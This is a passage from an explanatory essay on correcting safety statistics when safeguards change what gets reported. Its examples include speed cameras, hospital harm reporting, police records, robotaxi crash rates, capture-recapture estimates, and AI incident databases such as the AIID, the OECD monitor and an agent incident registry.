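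The corrected figure depends on the prediction $\mu$. Mountain's model used accidents from 1980 to 1991, and roads had become safer since, so the team scaled its predictions down by 2 percent a year, or 24 percent for a camera installed in January 2001. Without this step, the model would have predicted too many crashes, and the estimate would have attributed years of general improvement to the cameras. The opposite error is possible if officials choose sites for a danger that the model leaves out, such as a blind bend. The method would then attribute some of the real danger to chance and understate the camera's effect.

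The size of the correction varies from place to place. The York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership's *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025) includes work by statisticians at Newcastle University, who describe two of their earlier studies of mobile cameras. At 56 sites in Northumbria, casualties fell by 32 percent, but the statisticians attributed only a 7 percent reduction to the cameras. At 22 sites in North Yorkshire, the correction lowered the estimated reduction from 28 to 20 percent. Their newer analysis of 50 sites in York and North Yorkshire found a 36 percent reduction after correction. But the area has over 800 sites, and the partnership chose these 50 because they had plenty of data. Sites with long records and many collisions may not be typical, so the 36 percent may not apply to the rest.

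Another approach is to compare treated sites with untreated ones that officials could have chosen. In *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?*, Graham, Naik and colleagues (2019) compared 771 English camera sites with 4,787 random points on roads in the same districts. A simple comparison of the changes in collisions suggested that cameras reduced them by 34 percent. The estimate fell to about 18 percent when the researchers kept only comparison points that resembled the camera sites in accident history, traffic and road type, and to between 14 and 16 percent after further adjustment. The result still depends on having measured the factors that officials used to choose sites. The researchers had no speed data for individual comparison sites, so they assumed that speeds there were similar because national averages were close to those at the camera sites.

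Analysts can also leave the bad years out of the baseline. TransportXtra's *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts* describes an analysis by a researcher named Finney, who excluded the period that officials had used to select each site. His baseline combined the years before that period with the time between selection and the camera's installation. In the junction example, this would give a baseline of five crashes and an effect of zero, without any model of similar sites. The method requires knowing which years officials looked at, and the earlier years have to be recent enough that roads and traffic haven't changed much.

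Finney concluded that regression to the mean explained the entire fall in deaths and serious injuries at the mobile camera sites he studied. Mountain and colleagues' estimate for fatal and serious crashes at fixed cameras is consistent with that conclusion because its interval includes zero. Graham and colleagues' 95 percent interval for all injury collisions is a fall of 7 to 22 percent, so their estimate is not consistent with it.

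## Correcting for safeguards that change what gets reported

The road-safety estimates above mostly assume that a crash of a given severity is equally likely to be recorded with or without the device. Many safeguards change that likelihood. Suppose a group of hospitals has 1,000 medication errors a year and staff report 10 percent of them, so the safety office receives 100 reports. The group then buys a system that checks each dose against the prescription and gives nurses a one-click form for reporting errors. The next year there are 500 errors and staff report 30 percent of them, so the office receives 150 reports. Reports have risen by 50 percent even though the number of errors has halved. The same can happen when an AI company starts using a better tool to detect misuse in its usage logs.

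In this example, exposure has stayed the same, the harm rate has halved and the recording probability has tripled, so the count changes by a factor of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A manager who sees only the 50 percent rise in reports can work out that errors fell only if the recording probability rose by more than 50 percent, from 10 to above 15 percent. If it stayed at 10 percent, there are now 1,500 errors. To find out whether errors fell, the manager needs evidence about the recording probability from a source other than the reports.

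### What hospitals hear about

The inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services has twice measured how much patient harm hospitals' own systems miss. Both times, reviewers identified harm in the medical records of a sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people 65 and older. The office then asked the hospitals whether their systems had picked up each event.

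The first comparison covered patients discharged in October 2008. All 189 hospitals had incident reporting systems, according to Fierce Healthcare, but HHS OIG estimated that these systems captured only 14 percent of harm events. Administrators explained that staff had not considered 61 percent of the events reportable. The remaining 25 percent were events that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

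The latest comparison, described in Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), began with 770 patients discharged in October 2018, among whom reviewers found 299 harm events. In 2023, 154 hospitals returned surveys about 266 of these events. Their systems had missed 49 percent, and it was unclear whether they had missed another 16 percent, so they had captured between 35 and 51 percent. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm, under which staff often did not think that what had happened to the patient counted.

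The rise from 14 percent to between 35 and 51 percent may not reflect progress, because the two figures measure different things. The earlier one covers only incident reporting systems, which depend on someone filing a report. The later one also covers other surveillance, which HHS OIG says includes systems run by a hospital pharmacy or set up to track infections. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* says only that hospitals may have become better at capturing harm.

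Any real improvement in recording of that size would make the files very misleading about safety. If the probability of recording an event rose from 14 to 35 percent, a hospital that harmed patients as often as before would have 2.5 times as many events on file, and one that had halved its harm would still have 25 percent more.

Even events that a hospital captures may not be reported to outside authorities. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured, but the hospitals reported 5. If a new law got hospitals to report all 15, the authorities would receive reports of three times as many of these events without any change in care.

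### More police and more recorded crime

Extra police officers can reduce crime while increasing recorded crime. Victims may be more willing to call if they expect someone to come, and officers with more time may record more of what they hear. Suppose an extra officer prevents ten crimes, four of which would have been recorded. If victims also report five other crimes they would otherwise have kept to themselves, and the police record them, recorded crime rises by one.

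Levitt, the economist behind the seat-belt estimates, measured this effect in three data sets in *The Relationship Between Crime Reporting and Police* (1998). He estimated that each additional officer results in reports of roughly five serious crimes that would otherwise have gone unreported. These extra reports make hiring police look less cost-effective than it is. Levitt considered the bias fairly small, too small to explain why so many earlier researchers had failed to find that police reduce crime.

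Changes in reporting seem to matter more for violent crime in Britain. Vollaard and Hamed (2012), in *Why the Police Have an Effect on Violent Crime After All*, used the British Crime Survey, which asks a sample of people about crimes they experienced, whether or not they told the police. In the survey data, more police were associated with less violent crime. Police records hid this effect because the recording of violent crime also rose with police numbers.

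After a victim reports a crime, the police still have to record it. In *Crime-recording: making the victim count* (2014), the police inspectorate for England and Wales estimated that forces had failed to record 19 percent of all crimes reported to them and 33 percent of violent ones. Raising the recorded share of reported violence from 67 to 90 percent would by itself increase recorded violence by about a third. Forces improved their recording in the following years, and recorded violence rose steeply while the survey showed no matching rise.

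### Driverless cars against human drivers

Crashes involving driverless cars are more likely to be reported than crashes involving only human drivers. Since 2021, federal regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, at first including almost any physical contact. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, estimates that in 41 percent of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers don't tell the police about more than half of all crashes, including about a third of those that injure someone. One reason, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), is that they want to avoid higher insurance premiums.

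In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, tried to make the two comparable. They started with 977 incidents that companies had reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They dropped about a quarter because the incident happened off public roads, a human was driving, or the event didn't amount to a crash. They then read the descriptions of the other 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 percent.

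Only Waymo published its mileage, about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so only its crash rate could be compared with that of human drivers. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles. The comparison depends heavily on which Waymo crashes are included.

| Waymo's driverless crashes | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
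|---|---|---|---|
| All that remained after the exclusions | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Judged "yes" or "maybe" police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Judged "yes" only | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

Teoh and colleagues use the middle row. Counting the "maybe" cases works against Waymo, and a check of their own judgments suggests the resulting count may be too high. Even among crashes the researchers were sure a reasonable person would report, the companies' filings mentioned police involvement in only 68 percent.

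The companies write the descriptions themselves, a weakness that works in Waymo's favor. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar test to a larger set of reports from all operators, and compared the model's answers with the separate data fields in each report. In 46 percent of the crashes where those fields named a police agency, the model judged the crash not reportable and the description never mentioned the police. The same was true of 18 percent of crashes in which an airbag had deployed. Teoh and colleagues avoided the airbag problem by counting every such crash as reportable. They may have missed other reportable crashes, but Waymo would match the human rate only if 203 of its 372 crashes were reportable, more than three times the number they found.

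The human crash rate used for comparison can also depend on police reporting. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but 35 percent lower in San Francisco. Human drivers had injury crashes about equally often in the two cities, 1.33 and 1.27 per million miles, yet San Francisco police recorded about half as many crashes per mile overall. Injuries occurred in 53 percent of recorded crashes there and 29 percent in Phoenix. San Francisco police could have produced this pattern by seldom recording minor crashes, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76 percent lower than the human rate.

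Waymo instead corrects for underreporting by raising the human crash rate. Over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82 percent. The analysts assume that police records miss 32 percent of human injury crashes, so they divide the recorded rate by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74 percent.

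There are good reasons to distrust the adjustment. Teoh and colleagues call the approach reasonable, but point out that it assumes the crashes human drivers don't report are similar to the minor ones that companies must report. Waymo concedes that the 32 percent is a national figure that may not fit its cities, and that a confidence interval for it is hard to calculate. For minor crashes, the adjustment would be much larger and less certain. Waymo's page gives the unreported share of property-damage crashes as 60 percent in one place and 69.7 percent in another, which would multiply the human rate by 2.5 and 3.3 respectively.

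Statisticians can also simulate the missing crashes. *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (2025) does this for an American crash sample with too few mild crashes, by drawing extra ones from a fitted distribution. The result then depends on whether that distribution is accurate in the range where there are hardly any data.

In Zipper (2026), *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, the engineer Henry Liu objects that Waymo decides what data to release and that its cars had mostly driven on slow urban streets. Teoh and colleagues partly address these objections because they are independent of Waymo and excluded freeways, but they still relied on Waymo's mileage figures. The choice of human drivers for comparison also matters. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo and Cruise, a rival that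 has since closed, with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. It found a lower crash rate for Waymo and a significantly higher one for Cruise.

Comparisons of these figures over time also need to account for a rule change. In June 2025, regulators raised the reporting threshold, bringing it closer to the one for human drivers, so companies' reports per mile should have fallen even if their cars drove exactly as before.

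### Outcomes too serious to leave out

The simplest correction is to count only events that are almost always recorded. Research on crime usually uses murder, because a dead body is likely to be reported however many officers are on duty. For cars, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment than the human benchmark and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death. Waymo does not adjust either figure for unreported human crashes. Any missing crashes would make the human rate too low, so the lack of adjustment can only understate Waymo's advantage.

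A safeguard can change which events are classed as serious. Researchers often treat a crash as serious if a truck had to tow a vehicle away. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the driverless company's car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Companies send a truck whenever a driverless car cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Damage can't explain the gap, because the driverless car is usually standing still when someone hits it. When any tow counted as serious, crashes while backing up made up 10.3 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained.

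Injury rates have a similar problem, because an empty driverless car has no one inside to hurt. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved an empty car. Among serious crashes, 28 percent of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66 percent of those with human drivers. When Jang kept only occupied driverless cars, the driverless figure rose to 44 percent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi should remove this effect, since their own trip will not be in an empty car. A city counting injuries might keep it, but should then also count any extra traffic from robotaxis driving empty.

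Agencies may also define "serious" differently. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans reported that Waymo's cars had crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times the rate of New York's for-hire vehicles. According to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, the researchers later retracted the safety analysis, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions. The comparison was based on three Waymo crashes and 16 for-hire vehicle crashes.

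This correction usually leaves few events to compare. Zipper cites a calculation by the researcher Matthew Raifman, who noted that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. American drivers average about 80 million miles per death, so Waymo's record looks worse. But at the American rate we would expect 1.6 deaths over that distance, and there would be a 47 percent chance of two or more. The engineer Phil Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of deaths would take around 2 billion miles.

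### Independent surveys and chart audits

An audit measures the recording probability directly. In the medication example, suppose reviewers search a random sample of patient charts from each year until they have found 100 errors for that year, then check which of those errors were reported. They find reports for 10 of the first year's errors and 30 of the second year's. Dividing each year's number of reports by its share gives 100 / 0.10 = 1,000 errors in the first year and 150 / 0.30 = 500 in the second, which are the true totals.

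The audit has to cover both years and sample enough errors. An audit done only after the new system arrived would give a recording probability of 30 percent, and a manager who applied that figure to the earlier reports as well would conclude that errors had risen from 333 to 500. With 100 errors in each sample, the 95 percent interval for the change in harm runs from a 74 percent fall to a 3 percent fall, but with 50 in each, it would include zero change.

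Chart reviewers can find only what somebody wrote in the chart. If the new dose-checking system also writes a note whenever it spots a discrepancy, reviewers will find errors in the second year that they would have missed in the first, so the safeguard will bias the audit as well as the reports. Surveys of crime victims do not depend on the police, but they cannot include murder victims, household surveys miss crimes against businesses, and people forget. Surveys also fail if the intervention changes what people regard as a crime. For example, a campaign against domestic violence could lead people to mention more assaults to interviewers even as it reduced the number that happened.

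### Outcomes the safeguard cannot affect

Sometimes the record contains another kind of event that goes through the same reporting process but that the safeguard has no way to prevent or cause. Researchers call it a comparison outcome, or a negative control. A system that checks drug doses should not affect how often visitors trip in the hospital car park. If reports of such falls triple after the hospitals introduce their one-click form, the form has probably tripled reporting. With exposure unchanged, the change in harm is then

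$$\frac{h_1}{h_0} = \frac{\text{ratio of medication reports}}{\text{ratio of fall reports}} = \frac{1.5}{3} = 0.5$$

The formula works only if reporting changed by the same factor for both kinds of event. If managers promoted the new form mainly to nurses who give out drugs, reports of falls might rise by only 20 percent. The calculation would then give 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, a 25 percent increase in medication errors, when they had halved. The method also fails if the safeguard affects the comparison outcome. Falls would be a poor choice, because nurses who spend more time scanning drugs may spend less time watching patients.

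Rear-end collisions allow a similar comparison for driverless cars. A driver has much more control over hitting the car in front than over being hit from behind. Among human drivers in two-vehicle rear-end crashes, the ratio of striking to struck vehicles is exactly 1, because every such crash has one of each. Teoh and colleagues found 2 crashes in which a Waymo car struck another vehicle and 13 in which another vehicle struck a Waymo car, a ratio of 0.15. Across all operators, Jang found a ratio of 0.12, with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 0.23. Calculating the ratio doesn't require mileage, and a reporting rule that applies equally to both kinds of crash cancels out.

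Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than into human-driven ones. The interval runs from 65 percent less often to 3 percent more often, so Waymo's cars are unlikely to be hit much more often, at least if the researchers judged correctly which crashes were reportable. If driverless cars were hit more often, perhaps because they brake abruptly, the ratio would fall even if they were no less likely to hit others.

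Jang calculated the ratio from the recorded points of contact because sorting the crashes by the company's descriptions gave different results. The points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model classified only 7 of them that way from the descriptions.

### Estimating the total from two lists

If two incomplete lists cover the same events, their overlap gives a clue to how many events neither list contains. This method is called capture-recapture, after the biologists who mark some of the fish in a lake, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the number of events on each list, and $m$ the number on both. If the lists are independent, list A should contain the same share of list B's events as of all events, so $m/n_B = n_A/N$, and the estimated total is

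$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \, n_B}{m}$$

For example, staff reports contain 400 harm events, pharmacy records contain 500, and 200 events are in both. Staff reports therefore include 200 of the pharmacy's 500 events, or 40 percent. If they also include 40 percent of all events, the total is 400 / 0.40 = 1,000. The two lists together contain 700 different events, so an estimated 300 are on neither list.

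Independence is usually the assumption most likely to fail, because an event that is likely to appear on one list is often likely to appear on the other. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 harm events are conspicuous, such as a patient collapsing after the wrong drug. List A includes 80 percent of these and list B includes 90 percent. The other 800 are inconspicuous, and list A includes 10 percent of them and list B 20 percent. Within each group, the lists are independent.

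| | True total | List A | List B | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 200 | 160 | 180 | 144 |
| Inconspicuous | 800 | 80 | 160 | 16 |
| All events | 1,000 | 240 | 340 | 160 |

The formula gives 240 × 340 / 160 = 510, just over half the true total. The lists contain 420 different events, so the method estimates 90 unrecorded events, when there are 580. The overlap is large because the same collapses tend to appear on both lists, but the formula assumes that a large overlap means the lists are nearly complete. Two databases of AI incidents compiled from news stories would overlap for the same reason.

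More generally, if $a$ and $b$ are the chances that the two lists catch a given event, then in a large sample

$$\frac{\hat{N}}{N} \approx \frac{\text{average of } a \times \text{average of } b}{\text{average of } ab}$$

Here the ratio is 0.24 × 0.34 / 0.16 = 0.51. When $a$ and $b$ tend to be high for the same events, the ratio is below 1 and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if being on one list makes an event less likely to appear on the other, for instance because a nurse who has filed a report sees no need to tell the pharmacy.

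A safeguard that changes reporting also changes the size of the error, so the error doesn't cancel out in a comparison over time. Suppose the safeguard halves both kinds of event, to 100 and 400, and also trains staff to notice inconspicuous ones, so that list A now catches 50 percent of those. List A has 280 events, list B has 170, and 112 are on both. The resulting estimate of 425 is 17 percent lower than before the safeguard, although harm has fallen by 50 percent.

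If the analyst can tell which events are conspicuous, they can apply the formula to each group separately. In the table this gives the true totals, 160 × 180 / 144 = 200 conspicuous events and 80 × 160 / 16 = 800 others. This corrects only for differences that the lists record, and it cannot recover events that have no chance of getting onto one of the lists. A third list lets statisticians model some of the dependence between pairs of lists, but not a tendency of all three to catch the same events.

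Compiling one of the lists from a random sample, as a chart audit does, is a better protection. If reviewers draw charts at random and find every harm event in them, conspicuous events are no more likely than others to be on their list, and the overlap correctly measures how complete the staff reports are. If the reviewers miss the same subtle events that staff miss, the audit will overstate the recording probability and understate the harm, just as the two lists did.

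The formula also depends on accurate matching. If clerks fail to recognize a quarter of the 160 shared events as the same, the overlap drops to 120 and the estimate rises from 510 to 680. The higher estimate is closer to the truth only because two errors partly offset each other. Matching is hard even when the law requires detailed reports. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 filings to 977 separate incidents, because companies filed updates and contractors reported the same crashes.

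## Reading AI incident databases

American companies have to report crashes involving driverless cars, but hardly anyone has to report harm from other kinds of AI. The public learns about harm from chatbots, deepfakes or hiring software mostly from the news, and two large databases collect this coverage. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a nonprofit archive that relies on people to send in articles. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

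Both databases are growing fast. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reported over 750 incidents in the AIID, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460. That growth could come from a rise in the harm rate, exposure or the recording probability.

### From event to record

Anyone can send a report to the AIID, but 123 named contributors account for 84 percent of the submissions, most of which are news articles. Editors then decide what to include. According to Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), editors look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, actual harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. They do not investigate whether the allegations are true.

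The OECD mostly automates this work. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups that concern AI into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could have) and unrelated stories. An article that appears more than four days after the event is likely to create a second record, so a death, the lawsuit that follows and a later feature about both may count as three incidents. By 2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

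Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters an event must pass to reach either database. The table shows how these filters apply to two invented cases, the second adapted from one of their examples.

| Filter | A robotaxi hits a pedestrian | A bank's credit model marks down certain postcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone notices the harm | Bystanders see it | Each applicant sees only a refusal |
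| Attribution: someone recognizes the part AI played | The car has no driver | The bank gives no reason |
| Recording: a record exists and survives | The car's cameras film it | The bank replaces the model and deletes its logs |
| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | The company has to report it | No applicant can afford to sue |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | Dozens of outlets cover it | A local paper mentions it, in a language few contributors read |
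| Scope: the report fits the database's definition | It describes one event with one victim | It describes a pattern |

An incident reaches the database only if it passes all six filters, so the chances of passing each one multiply. If a dramatic accident has a 90 percent chance at each filter, 53 percent of such accidents are recorded. If a quiet harm has a 40 percent chance at each, 0.4 percent are. Sudden, novel harms to English-speaking consumers are the most likely to be recorded, especially when AI is obviously to blame. Cases of biased software that end up in court are less likely to be recorded, and slow harm spread over many poor or remote people is mostly missing.

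The scope filter makes safeguards hard to evaluate because the AIID usually includes a near miss only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. Editors count a near miss when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not when the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. Suppose a robot malfunctions ten times a year and workers stop it each time. The manufacturer then adds an automatic shutdown that works nine times out of ten. The number of events eligible for the database falls from ten to one, although the robot malfunctions as often as before. A researcher using the database to measure how well the shutdown works would find its one failure and none of its nine successes.

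Companies also have a reason to keep incidents to themselves. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) points out that a company's honest account of what its product did wrong is what a plaintiff's lawyer would most like to obtain. McGregor, who founded the AIID, writes that after eight years companies have not shared their incidents the way McGregor had hoped.

### Driverless cars in the news and in official files

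California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on its roads to report each collision within ten days and its mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used these reports to check the AIID. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AIID recorded at most four autonomous-vehicle incidents in any month, while California received as many as 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12. Allowing for a two-month lag in news coverage raised it to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

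The researchers also borrowed an idea from epidemiology and sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They did this separately for each source. The phases agreed in 15.3 percent of months, when chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7 percent. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

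$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} = 0.06$$

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Biased news coverage may not be the only cause of the mismatch. The AIID series includes incidents outside California and Teslas under human supervision, so it would not match the official files even if it were complete. It also contains very few incidents, which makes its monthly counts noisy. If collisions averaged ten a month with a standard deviation of five, and a database picked up 8 percent of them at random, its monthly counts would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the true ones. Whatever the causes, nobody could have used the AIID to tell in which months California's collisions were rising.

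Abraham and colleagues then looked for the effects of 17 events, including fatal crashes, new regulations and company decisions, by comparing the six months before each with the six months after. No change was significant after they corrected for running so many tests. Incidents changed in the expected direction after six events, in the opposite direction after eight, and hardly at all after three.

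Cruise suspended its robotaxi service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In official records, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose slightly, because the case drew so much press coverage. A researcher using only the AIID might have concluded that the suspension caused more incidents.

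Abraham and colleagues suggest that companies respond to accidents so quickly that the months after a crash reflect both the accident and the company's response. That may be true of Uber, which stopped testing within nine days of a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018. But the test could hardly have detected any effect. The AIID series averages 3.5 incidents per six months. Even a policy that ended all incidents would only have lowered the count to zero, which happens by chance about 3 percent of the time. With 17 tests, a 3 percent result is not significant. The lack of a detectable effect is therefore very little evidence of whether any of the policies worked.

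The researchers conclude that experts who know the industry have to interpret the incidents. They show that someone can identify Cruise's arrival in California in 2022 and its exit in 2023 as turning points from the AIID's reports, without the official files. But the researchers already knew the official figures, so a fair test would need experts who did not.

### Did TikTok's policy reduce deepfakes?

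The same team also analyzed 296 deepfake incidents from 2017 to 2025, and this time found a significant improvement. In the three months after TikTok updated its rules on manipulated media in August 2020, their measure of risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations (corrected p = 0.002). They conclude that platform rules can suppress deepfakes, while broad measures such as the EU AI Act have not.

Their measure is the logarithm of the recorded incidents divided by the number a model predicts. The prediction depends on time, Google searches for "deepfake", and the popularity of eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. Measured risk can therefore fall because fewer incidents were recorded or because the model predicted more.

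The AIID has only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month for this period, so the six months around TikTok's policy would typically contain one or two. Contributors could easily have missed one. If one incident happened before the policy and one after, and they found only the first, deepfakes would seem to have vanished. The database launched publicly a few months after the policy, about two years before December 2022 according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022). A research assistant gathered the first records by searching Google and opening relevant links in the top three pages of results (AI Incident Database, *Initial Collection Methodology*). The launch may have changed how people found incidents at nearly the same time as TikTok changed its rules.

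Other details count against the policy as the cause. When the researchers let an algorithm find the turning points in the series, it placed the start of the low-risk period in July 2020, a month before the policy. Recorded incidents rose in that period, from an average of 0.2 a month to 0.3, so the apparent improvement came from a higher prediction. By the same test, a Facebook contest for deepfake-detection software in December 2019 raised risk by 1.77 standard deviations. Crediting TikTok's policy with the fall would also mean blaming the contest for the rise. It is more likely that both changes came from a tiny count moving by an incident or so.

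The policy may still have worked. A researcher could test this by comparing deepfakes on TikTok with those on platforms that had not changed their rules, which would remove the effect of any change in reporting that affected all the platforms equally. This comparison would need far more incidents than the database has.

### Estimating harm and use separately

Mengesha and colleagues accept that the databases miss most harm, and use them only to set a minimum estimate of harm. The analyst first defines who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period, then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Direct measurement is best, then a combination of indirect sources, then expert judgment. If the experts cannot agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

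Their main example is the question of how many conversations between Americans and chatbots about suicide or self-harm end with the chatbot encouraging the user, or failing to discourage them. The databases do little to answer it. In the AIID, a language model found 2 matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but a few of the later records summarize many cases, so the estimated number of harms rose from 2 to at least 10,014. In the OECD's monitor, matches rose from 8 to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories by hand, 1 remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025. Depending on how one counts, the increase is threefold, sixfold, tenfold or five-thousandfold.

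For a better estimate, the researchers started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to all American chatbot users, estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had also published how often its models responded badly in difficult test conversations. The researchers assumed that 60 percent of responses were bad until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent after that.

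| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The number of harmful conversations rose, even though each conversation became less likely to be harmful. The researchers call this pattern "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, they estimated a 59 percent probability that the trend was mitigating and a 10 percent probability that it was worsening, with 32 percent for no clear answer.

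Dividing harm by exposure is the right approach, but the result depends almost entirely on one company's tests. The harm estimate is exposure multiplied by the share of bad responses, so dividing it by exposure returns that share. If only ChatGPT improved, and it handled two-thirds of the conversations, the share of bad responses would have fallen to 42 percent instead of 33. The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably also too high, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its tests.

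The researchers declined to give a trend for two of their other questions, on cyberattacks and deepfake scams. Attackers don't announce their attempts, and nobody reports most of the failed ones, so there is no good way to estimate exposure.

### When comparing years helps

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals because a stable bias cancels out. The bias cancels out only if a database records the same share of harms each year.

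There are good reasons to expect the share to change. In November 2024 the OECD replaced its older classification software with language models, and it has since been reclassifying earlier records to match. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as adaptive, with a growing set of rules. Before 2019 a deepfake incident often took years to come to light, but since 2021 the median delay has been one day. A well-publicized lawsuit over a suicide can also lead other families to search a relative's phone for chatbot conversations.

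In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a group of insurers and AI researchers tried to find out whether AI is becoming safer per use (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). They combined AIID incidents, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic into one index, and measures of use such as active users and business spending into another. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. The same fall would appear if AI were as dangerous per use as before but the share of failures that people recorded had dropped to a fifth of its earlier level. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting is growing because AI failures are becoming too ordinary to make the news.

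They checked their result by leaving out one or two data sources at a time, and the ratio still fell in 44 of 45 combinations. This shows that no single source drives the result, but the check would not detect a loss of interest among both journalists and litigants.

The company disclosures include Anthropic's account bans and OpenAI's content removals. Trout and colleagues warn that these figures rise when a company invests in detection, and that they include harm prevented as well as harm done. Bans also protect users, so a rising number could mean that users are safer. The researchers think counting prevented harm makes their estimate of the improvement cautious. That is true only if prevented harm has grown as a share of the total, because each series is measured relative to its own first year and a constant share would not change the result.

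### Safeguards in a list of failures

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a newer catalog that covers AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. It contains 487 events made public since 2022, drawn from news stories, security advisories and researchers' demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues tried to record what happened to any safeguard involved, such as a filter or an approval step, but the sources lacked this information for 390 events. They add that successful safeguards are seldom reported, and conclude that the registry cannot show how well safeguards work.

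Someone could easily try to make such an estimate anyway from a table of the results. The table covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action itself, and gives the number that involved real harm.

| How independently the system acted | All records | Attacks and accidents in real use | Researchers' reports and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
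| Needed human approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Partly autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Differences in reporting make human approval appear to cut the chance of harm from 54 to 8 percent in the first column. Nearly all the records for systems that needed approval came from researchers, who usually report a weakness before anyone gets hurt. Among events in real use, most records involve harm at every level of independence, since harm is often what made the event public.

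Approval steps may still work. If they do, people catch mistakes before they cause harm, and few events from systems with approval steps would reach the registry. The registry contains only two such events from real use, which is what we would expect if approval worked very well or if few companies used it. To tell which, we would need to know how many occasions there were for something to go wrong, as with the crises in which deterrence had already failed.

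### What reporting laws add

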